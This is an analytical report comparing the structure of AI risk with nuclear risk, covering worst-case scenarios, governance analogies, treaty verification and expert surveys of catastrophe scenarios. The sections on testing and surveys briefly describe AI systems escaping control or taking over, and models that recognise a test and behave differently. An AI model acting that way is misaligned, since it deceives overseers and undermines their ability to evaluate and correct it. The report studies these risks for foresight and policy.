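# How AI risk differs in structure from nuclear risk, and what that means for foresight and testing

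## What a canonical worst case is, and how nuclear war became one

People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. The statement calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers; and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The statement only ranks priorities, but the headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear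 War".

The three risks in that sentence are of different kinds. Nuclear war is an event, pandemics are a class of events with centuries of past cases, and "extinction from AI" names a technology and a result but not what happens in between. The organisers may well have left that out on purpose, since they wanted a succinct text that would make severe risks easier to discuss, and people who disagree about the mechanism can all sign a sentence that doesn't specify one. But if asked exactly what they fear from AI, the signers may give several answers, whereas people asked the same about nuclear weapons tend to give one.

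### Agreed, specified, dominant

In this report, a canonical worst case is an outcome that is agreed, specified and dominant. It is agreed if experts and rival governments all name it when asked what they most want to avoid. It is specified if analysts can describe its causes and effects, preferably with numbers. It is dominant if preventing it would prevent most of the harm people fear from the technology. An outcome can have some of these properties without the others; for example, everyone may agree to fear something that nobody can describe. The term and the three-part division are meant for this comparison and are not standard in either field.

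A large exchange of warheads between nuclear powers has all three, or comes close. To start with agreement, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed in the *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022) that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, pointed out in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022) that the five had never before affirmed this together. The declaration is very strong evidence that rivals name the same outcome, though weak evidence of restraint, since Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later.

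*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) is a good public source for specifications of nuclear war. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of the US Congress, prepared it for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It works through four attacks of increasing size, each with one version against the United States and one against the Soviet Union.

| Attack | Estimated early deaths |
|---|---|
| One city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 220,000 to 2.5 million |
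| Oil refineries, with ten missiles or bombers | About 5 million Americans, or about 1 million Soviet citizens |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Up to 20 million Americans, or more than 10 million Soviet citizens |
| Military and economic targets, with a large part of the arsenal | 70 to 160 million Americans, or 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population |

The analysts attributed the wide ranges to wind, season, time of day and how many people reach a shelter. Their first finding was that the effects nobody can calculate matter at least as much as the ones they tried to calculate. They could not say whether the survivors' economy would recover before stocks ran out, or how many people would starve the following winter. So "specified" means that an analyst can write down the attack, the causes of death and the main unknowns, and that another analyst can check the work,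 even if the estimates are imprecise.

The same figures bear on dominance. Even the low American estimate for the largest attack is more than three times the high estimate for the attack on silos and bases. Dominance also depends on a judgement about likelihood, and a smaller attack could be more likely. But the cases are not independent. The Office of Technology Assessment described the largest attack as what people generally take to be the culmination of escalation, and people fear a small nuclear attack in large part because of what could follow it.

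### How the picture formed

Nuclear war's status as a canonical worst case began with two public demonstrations. On 6 August 1945, one bomb burned out 4.4 square miles of Hiroshima and killed 70,000 to 80,000 people. Three days later, at Nagasaki, hills confined the worst of the damage to about 1.8 square miles, and 35,000 to 40,000 people died. These figures come from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946). The Survey reports that more than 110 engineers, architects, doctors and other specialists took part in the field study over ten weeks in autumn 1945. Britain sent its own team, whose findings appear in the British Mission to Japan's *The Effects of the Atomic Bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*.

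The investigators worked out the area over which brick buildings had collapsed. They found that people inside a concrete building 3,600 feet from the point below the explosion showed no signs of harm from gamma rays, while people at a similar distance behind wooden walls fell ill. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey reported that its staff then asked, "What if the target for the bomb had been an American City?" To forecast the casualties, they allowed for differences in construction and crowding and applied the Japanese casualty rates to Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx.

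The death toll from the atomic bombings was always less certain than the physics. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, traces two sets of estimates. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 110,000 deaths across both cities. Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s estimated about 210,000, after adding groups that the earlier count had missed, including commuters and Korean forced labourers. Wellerstein sees no sound way to choose between the two estimates or to settle on a figure in between.

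In 1946 the atomic bomb was still seen as a weapon that a nation could survive. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey accepted that no defence would hold against a full and sustained attack, but recommended shelters, dispersed industry and evacuation plans, arguing that the bomb "has limits of which wise planning will take prompt advantage".

The hydrogen bomb removed the inherent limit on a weapon's explosive power. After the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to develop a weapon that would obliterate 100 or more square miles, according to its memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. That is over twenty times the burned area of Hiroshima. The commission's scientific advisers, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, explained that in such a bomb an ordinary atomic explosion ignites deuterium,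 a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and the energy released is proportional to the amount used, so a designer can make the bomb more powerful by adding more. Only the problem of delivery limits its size. The majority of the General Advisory Committee (1949) concluded that a weapon with no inherent limit was "a threat to the future of the human race". Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, who wrote separately, called its existence a danger to humanity as a whole. President Truman went ahead with the bomb in early 1950 despite these objections.

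Nobody had built the weapon when the committee wrote this. Its members put the chance of success within five years at only somewhat better than even, and they thought only an actual test would settle whether a given design worked. They could still state the scale of the harm because it grew with a quantity they could compute. Later tests supplied the remaining detail. According to its published summary, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), the official American manual, records the increase in yields from thousands of tons of TNT to millions, and its third edition draws on the atmospheric tests of 1962, laboratory work and computer simulation.

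War plans supplied the last part, the number of bombs. In a full pre-emptive strike, the first integrated American plan, drawn up in 1960, would have sent more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, with three weapons for a city the size of Nagasaki, each about four times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed it (National Security Archive, *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"*, 2004). The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in June 1961 that the full force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, and that striking first would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet forces able to hit back (Unredacted, *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets*, 2011). A month later, President Kennedy was told in a briefing that a Soviet surprise attack would kill 48 to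 71 million Americans outright (excerpts in National Security Archive, 2014).

Arms control specialists Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early in their development. This is about half right. Investigators could quantify the destruction of a city within months. The claim that the human race was at risk came four years later, with a different weapon, and its most extreme versions still depend on effects that are hard to calculate, such as the climate cooling known as nuclear winter.

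### War, warheads and reactors

"Nuclear risk" also covers two dangers other than war. One is the accidental detonation of a weapon, for example in a plane crash or a fire. The harm would be that of a single explosion, unless a government mistook it for the start of an attack. The other is a reactor accident, in which a power plant releases radioactive material. The plant cannot explode like a warhead. Engineers can write safety rules for warheads and reactors and test against them, but they have no way to run such tests for a war.

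Comparisons between AI and nuclear risk variously refer to war, reactor accidents and the spread of weapons. The 2023 statement refers to war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors, Afina and Lewis explain, visit civil plants to make sure that no material goes to military programmes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses two of these comparisons, beginning with the Cuban Missile Crisis and later citing the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as lessons for AI companies. Each comparison may be fair on its own terms, but it is misleading to combine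 them by assuming that AI risk is as severe as nuclear war and as testable as a reactor.

### What people mean by AI, and by its dangers

The AI systems at issue are large models. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on huge amounts of text, images and code, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier models of 2023 are far behind those of late 2026. An AI agent is a model that is given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. It plans, acts, checks the result and continues, often without anyone approving each step. By late 2026 frontier models routinely work this way, alone or in teams.

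AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses across the economy. Nuclear engineers can tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but Klyman and Piliero find no similar distinction in AI, where a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Writers on AI risk usually sort the dangers into three groups, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does. Misuse covers people who do harm with AI, for instance through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Misalignment covers AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. People fear this will lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer stop or correct the systems. Systemic risks are harms to society as a whole, such as mass unemployment, power held by very few people, or people gradually losing the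 ability to run their own affairs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a further distinction, which applies across these groups, between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable AI. An accumulative one builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event triggers its collapse.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead divide AI risk into four categories by cause: malicious use, competitive pressure, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two pathways to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI with goals of its own. None of these categories or pathways is an outcome; misuse, for example, could lead to a pandemic or a lasting dictatorship.

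Three terms help separate causes from outcomes. An end state is the final harm. An initiating event is the first failure or decision in a chain that can lead to that harm. A threat model describes who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and with what result. For nuclear war, the end state is the large exchange. An initiating event might be a clash at sea, such as the one in October 1962 when American warships dropped depth charges near a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine. The briefing Kennedy heard contained a threat model in which the Soviet Union attacks by surprise in the autumn of 1963, opens with missiles from submarines against American bomber bases, and kills tens of millions.

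An AI example can follow the same form. In one sketched by Hendrycks and colleagues, the initiating event is a research team's open release of a model with strong biological skills, which the team hopes will speed up medicine. A small group then uses the model to design and make a pathogen, and spreads it. The end state is a pandemic. This chain is as easy to follow as the nuclear one, but it covers only one of many AI dangers. A model that escapes its developers' control would need a different chain with a different end. Work on such chains is still under way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) responds to what it calls a recognised need for more detailed threat models.

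Some writers name a worst outcome for AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, names the loss of control of a misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. It acknowledges, though, that the exact nature of the risk from AI is "currently undetermined". Other writers start from a less specific outcome. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, supposes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and asks which scenarios could have led there.

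## How analysts have compared AI risk with nuclear risk

Most published comparisons of AI with nuclear technology are about governance: who should make the rules, what a treaty could limit and how compliance would be checked. They mention the worst outcome of each technology mostly in passing, as a reason why a nuclear institution would or would not work for AI. They are still useful here because they identify differences between the two technologies, some of which matter for testing and foresight as well as for treaties.

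### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), from Uppsala University, is the broadest survey, reviewing 43 works that look to nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then checked their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, explicitly discuss a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and make recommendations for AI. These rules are reasonable for a review of lessons, but they bias the sample because they probably exclude works that rejected the analogy and recommended nothing for AI.

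Some of the studies cover the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. Katja Grace examined how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that his success was limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord documented how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they have a powerful system, since their key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

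Studies of international security deal with rivalry between states. Most of these authors decline to call competition in AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Stafford and colleagues instead built a model that combines features of nuclear rivalry and a patent race. In their model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Other authors adapt nuclear deterrence to AI.

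Researchers who study international institutions often ask whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and most stress the limits of that model. Those who study domestic safety regulation borrow ideas from the regulation of nuclear power plants, aviation, medicines and finance. Wasil and colleagues, for example, want developers to show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance, a principle that Hatz describes as a cornerstone of nuclear safety regulation. Others study nuclear liability law, or systems for reporting accidents and near misses.

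The work on domestic regulation is the most closely related to testing, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. The optimism is probably due partly to the use of reactors as the precedent. Regulators can set a limit on acceptable reactor failures, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a nuclear war.

Analysts across these areas tend to name the same similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, could change society greatly and matter to the balance of power. Analysts often base the comparison only on the size of the possible harm, since nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. They also agree on many of the differences. AI is software rather than a physical object, it advances much faster, and private companies lead its development. Compliance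 with limits on AI is hard to verify, and there is no global consensus on its risks like the one these analysts believe followed Hiroshima.

The review's central finding is that many uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be alike. Analysts can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, even to describe how AI differs. They can also draw warnings from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI proposal with the same flaw would likely get the same response. Finally, bold nuclear proposals widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Niels Bohr, a leading physicist of the time, appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic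 energy, so an international monopoly on AI computing power is at least conceivable.

These uses are real, but none helps anyone estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is or what it would look like. Hatz also reports a caution from several of the authors that there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to see which of its lessons generalise.

### When a nuclear model would fit

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, gives a more conditional answer. It compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of how those technologies are governed.

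Vermeer compares four technologies by whether they pose security or safety risks, have both civilian and military uses, have high barriers to competing in their development, and involve physical assets that someone can control. Only nuclear technology has all four characteristics. Encryption poses risks and has military uses, but the barriers are low and it involves few physical assets to control. The Internet has controllable hardware, but it posed no overt danger to human safety when it began.

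In the discussion, Vermeer adds a fifth characteristic, consensus on risk, and much of the argument depends on it. According to Vermeer, everyone agrees that nuclear technology poses very high security risks. Scientists once reached a similar consensus about genetic engineering. In the 1970s, leading scientists worried that modified microorganisms might spread and cause cancer in people. They called for a voluntary worldwide pause on certain experiments, and academic and industrial laboratories observed it. In 1975, about 140 participants, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. The questions were narrow and technical, and the community was small. Agreement was much harder to reach on editing human embryos, where more people had a stake and many of the questions were ethical.

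AI looks more like the embryo case. Vermeer points out that a 2023 open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and that even many of its signers ignored it.

One reason is that nuclear scenarios were better specified. Analysts could describe realistic wars in which states fire hundreds or thousands of warheads, destroy each other and bring on a nuclear winter. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios for AI catastrophe "currently lack the same detail, rigor, and clear applicability to policymaking". This was arguably too harsh on individual scenarios even then, since Hendrycks and colleagues had sketched an engineered pandemic in 2023 in steps that are easy to understand. The criticism is fairer when applied to AI risk as a whole.

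Vermeer argues that whether a nuclear model suits AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. The model could fit if AI takes substantial resources to acquire and use, has important military uses, threatens broad harm and involves physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If all parties also agree on the need to reduce certain risks, something like an IAEA for AI might help, provided it assures other countries that they can share in the benefits without building their own AI industry. Vermeer considers the Internet a better guide if AI poses minimal risks, and genetic engineering a better one if AI is dangerous but easy to build. In the latter case, Vermeer also warns against repeating the American government's failed attempt to restrict the spread of encryption software.

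The same model can fit different scenarios at different times, which makes it hard to classify. A frontier model takes enormous resources to train. But if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), other people can run and modify copies without paying for the training. A model could therefore move from the nuclear scenario to the genetic-engineering one.

### The critics' case

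Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that nobody can restrict access to its ingredients, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree.

They point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and that weapons dominate the politics of the technology. The most common uses of AI are likely to be commercial or, within armed forces, tools such as decision support. They accept that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but regard this as uncertain. They also compare AI with having more physics PhDs, which also makes such weapons easier to get but which nobody regulates like a weapon. This comparison is weak by their own reasoning, because people can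 copy trained models but not physicists. Later in the same article, they stress that trained models are software and that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about ingredients is stronger. They describe nuclear governance as essentially an export cartel, whose members control plutonium and enriched uranium. Such a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the materials elsewhere. AI's closest equivalent to these materials is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But there are reports of large-scale smuggling of restricted chips into China. Chinese companies may also catch up in time, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

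Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one crude bomb transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the benefit of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This is a large exception, since superintelligence is what many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons fear. For less advanced AI, they would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

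Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more sympathetic to the analogy but argues that analysts have neglected three parts of it: command and control, safety, and the habit of describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project. (The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025.) On command and control, the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, which could directly kill millions of people. The heads of AI companies also make consequential decisions alone when they release a model, but the harm comes later, when other people use the model for malicious ends. Gibbons lists biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, market manipulation, false information and even a takeover of the internet. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful to the extent that it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

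Gibbons quotes "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, on the difference between a launch and a release. They write that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that the general public can use and improve. This seems right, and it matters for foresight because a president considering a launch knows roughly what the weapon will do, while a company considering a release has to guess what users will do with the model, including things nobody has thought of yet. In a later discussion, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) concluded that countries should work on governing AI at home before they aim for international frameworks, as with nuclear weapons.

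Hatz argues that objections of this kind overlook most of what the analogy is for. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, finding that out is itself a lesson. This is a sound defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support an IAEA for AI, the proposal that Horowitz and Kahn attack. Hatz does not try to defend that proposal, and the review reports that many scholars think it inappropriate to copy any single institution.

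The remaining disagreement is about where effort should go. Horowitz and Kahn think that time spent on nuclear-style bodies takes time away from more practical work. Hatz thinks scholars should keep examining the analogy because policymakers already use it. It is hard to deny that they do, given that Horowitz and Kahn open their own article with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holding up the IAEA as an example.

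### Did Hiroshima create a consensus?

Analysts commonly argue that the world came to agree about nuclear weapons because it had seen what they do, and that AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Several studies that Hatz reviewed contrast the disagreement about AI with a unified response to the bombing. Horowitz and Kahn refer to a "unique global consensus on nuclear dangers" and attribute it to the weapon's specific and destructive use. Vermeer also points to the images of hydrogen bomb tests and accidents such as Chernobyl, and suspects that AI may never inspire the same public fear.

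No AI system has killed people on anything like the scale of Hiroshima in one event, but the comparison oversimplifies the nuclear history. The Baruch Plan came less than a year after Hiroshima and failed, although the governments involved all knew what had happened there. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose account Hatz summarises, argue that the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The five nuclear powers first jointly affirmed in 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought.

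After Hiroshima, surveys of the ruins quickly produced agreement on the physical facts. The bomb also made radical proposals respectable for a few years, from 1944 to 1951 according to Zaidi and Dafoe, in one of the studies Hatz reviewed. But at the end of 1945 people still disagreed about what to do about the weapon, and even about whether a nation could survive an attack with it.

The nuclear outcome that people now fear most, an exchange of warheads between nuclear powers, has never happened. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki, one country dropped two atomic bombs on another that had none. Analysts had to work out what an exchange would be like from measurements, tests and war plans. So a canonical worst case does not need to have happened, but it seems to need some evidence that people can extrapolate from.

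Consensus can form without a disaster. The biologists at Asilomar agreed to restrict experiments whose dangers were still uncertain, but they had a much narrower question to settle than AI researchers do, and far fewer people to persuade.

Vermeer suggests that a pause on AI development might have better prospects after an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks. It might, but one AI disaster would probably teach people less than Hiroshima did. People who knew that one bomb had destroyed a city could easily infer what many bombs would do to many cities. An epidemic started with the help of AI would be strong evidence about AI and biology, but weak evidence about whether people could lose control of AI systems.

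### What inspectors can see

Whether AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology depends on what the inspector is looking for. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), distinguishes two tasks that writers on AI often conflate. The IAEA monitors civilian programmes within a country, while arms control verification establishes whether countries are keeping to limits they have agreed with each other. The methods range from very intrusive inspections to remote sensors. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to both tasks have been political rather than technical.

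Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than seismological findings. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

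Daley then imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Inspectors could examine data centres and their power sources, which are large and visible. The agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they had used the machines, and chips could use cryptography to confirm those logs without revealing the training process. A joint secretariat would compare the logs with inventories of chips and request access if something looked wrong.

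Each improvement in verification can make something else worse. Giving inspectors more access increases assurance but can expose secrets that a rival could exploit. Better AI analysis tools help inspectors catch more cheating but also let them infer more of what they were not supposed to learn. Domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more assurance. Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic", because some arms control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept either.

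Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of three types of nuclear agreement and reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to Hatz's summary, AI verification problems might be reduced to levels that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, if the effort concentrates on things like chips and the technical methods are ready in time.

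Even if Baker is right, such monitoring would measure only how much computing went into a model. Inspectors could not tell from a log whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether it would follow its operators' instructions. An inspector who counts warheads learns much more about the possible harm, because physicists know what one warhead does.

### Which differences matter for testing and foresight

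The table lists eight features on which the two technologies differ. Most appear in the literature that Hatz reviewed, but the last, whether the hazard can react to a test, is not among the differences in the review.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Most people fear one outcome, a large exchange of warheads. | People fear several outcomes, from pandemics to loss of control. | Testing and foresight |
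| Physical inputs | A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to get. | Training a frontier model needs advanced chips, but a finished model is easy to copy. | Treaties only |
| Number of uses | The technology has two main uses, weapons and power. | The technology has uses across the economy, and each can go wrong in its own way. | Testing and foresight |
| Who controls it | Governments own the weapons and decide whether to use them. | Private companies build most models, and users decide what to do with them. | Treaties only |
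| Visibility to inspectors | Inspectors can count missiles and track nuclear material. | Inspectors can see data centres and check logs, which reveal little about what a model can do. | Treaties only |
| Demonstrated harm | The destruction of two cities gave analysts data to extrapolate from. | No single event has caused harm on that scale. | Foresight |
| Pace of change | A weapon design can stay in service for decades. | Developers may replace a model within months. | Testing and foresight |
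| Reaction to tests | A warhead behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. | A model may recognise a test and behave differently. | Testing |

Physical inputs, control and visibility determine what a treaty could restrict, who would have to agree to it and whether anyone would notice cheating, but not whether a model is safe. If chips were as easy to track as plutonium, an international body could decide who trains large models, but it would still need to work out what to test those models for. The one exception is that, under the agreement Daley imagines, a rival would learn from a declared training run that a stronger model may be coming. That would help the rival foresee when the model might arrive, but not what harm it might do.

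Much of the case against the nuclear analogy depends on these three features. The critics could therefore be right that an IAEA for AI would fail without that changing the prospects for safety testing.

The end state matters more, because a tester has to know which failure to look for. Panda and McKeon see "no shortage of worst-case scenarios" for AI, but they think two fears dominate at present: a rogue superintelligence, and an adversary that crosses some important threshold first. Testing a model might provide evidence on the first fear, but no test of a single model could rule out the second, because it concerns the balance between states.

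*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), compares AI risk to the uncertain cascades of a nuclear winter rather than to all-or-nothing nuclear war. Its examples include disinformation that spreads distrust and social media algorithms that increase polarisation. If this comparison is right, much of the harm would come from interactions among many systems and people, and developers could miss it even if they tested each model carefully.

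General-purpose AI models take more work to test because they have so many uses. Engineers can list the conditions a warhead will meet in storage, transport and flight, but a general-purpose model has to handle whatever its users give it, and an AI agent with access to tools can also change its surroundings as it works. Test results for AI models also go out of date sooner because the models change quickly. A measurement of one warhead remains informative about others of the same design for as long as they are in service, with some allowance for ageing, but a result for an AI model applies to that model with the tools it had at the time and is less informative about its successor.

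Some AI models detect when they are being tested, and this has no close nuclear precedent. A government may hide a nuclear test underground or lie about the size of its arsenal, but the warhead itself does not react to inspection. An engineer who measures a warhead has to allow for faulty instruments and perhaps a dishonest owner. Someone who tests an AI model also has to allow for the possibility that the model behaves well only because it has detected the test.

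## The view that AI has many worst cases and no agreed one

Many people who worry about AI think it could lead to several catastrophes that have little in common. They think it is a mistake to look for AI's equivalent of nuclear war, because a government that planned around one catastrophe would leave its citizens exposed to the rest.

The argument starts from the many uses of a general-purpose technology, each of which can go wrong in its own way. The failures differ in their causes, victims and speed. A terrorist who releases an engineered virus means to kill, and the virus could reach most countries within weeks. If employers gradually replace their staff with AI, nobody needs to intend harm, people who live on wages suffer first, and the damage may take decades to show.

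If this is right, AI has no canonical worst case. People who study different dangers name different outcomes, so none is agreed. Analysts can specify some of these outcomes individually, but no single account of causes and effects covers them all. No outcome is dominant either, because a country that prevented every engineered pandemic would have done nothing to prevent mass unemployment or a dictatorship that relies on AI.

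The step from many failures to many worst cases needs more support than the rest of the argument. Electricity is also used everywhere, yet most electrical failures are small, as are most AI failures. The step holds only if several quite different AI failures could each grow into a catastrophe. Surveys can at least show whether experts believe this.

### What the experts fear

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

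In the first scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people end up extinct or powerless. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The fourth is a war between humans that becomes a catastrophe only because of developments in AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

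The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other" it was 20 percent. Most researchers did not spread their estimates this evenly. Sixty-four percent gave at least three of the scenarios 10 percent or less, while every scenario had at least one researcher who gave it 70 percent or more.

Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been 28 points, because for each option one sixth of them would be 83 points above the mean of about 17 percent and the rest 17 points below it. The actual disagreement was between a third and two thirds of that. The respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as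 certain as the odds on a fair die).

These answers are now more than six years old, and the scenarios overlap, as Clarke later acknowledged. Three of the five involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined 50 percent. Counted as one scenario, they are the clear favourite, so the amount of disagreement depends partly on how finely the scenarios are divided. Takeover by unaligned AI was also the most common scenario in the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), although some interviewees put more emphasis on instability, extreme inequality and the collapse of institutions.

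*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger survey, of 272 experts from 37 countries, carried out between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years, assuming that nobody takes new measures against them. The table shows the five they rated most severe.

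| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

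The severity scores are almost level, and most of the intervals overlap. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent of the experts chose it. Centralised power followed with 23.5 percent and large-scale disinformation with 22.1 percent. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each would have got 12.5 percent, about half the share of the top risk.

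The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which is the sort of evidence the further premise needs. But the bar for a catastrophe was fairly low. It included more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and a loss of that size is far less harmful than a large nuclear exchange. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. They also warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and they caution against adding up the 18 probabilities because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

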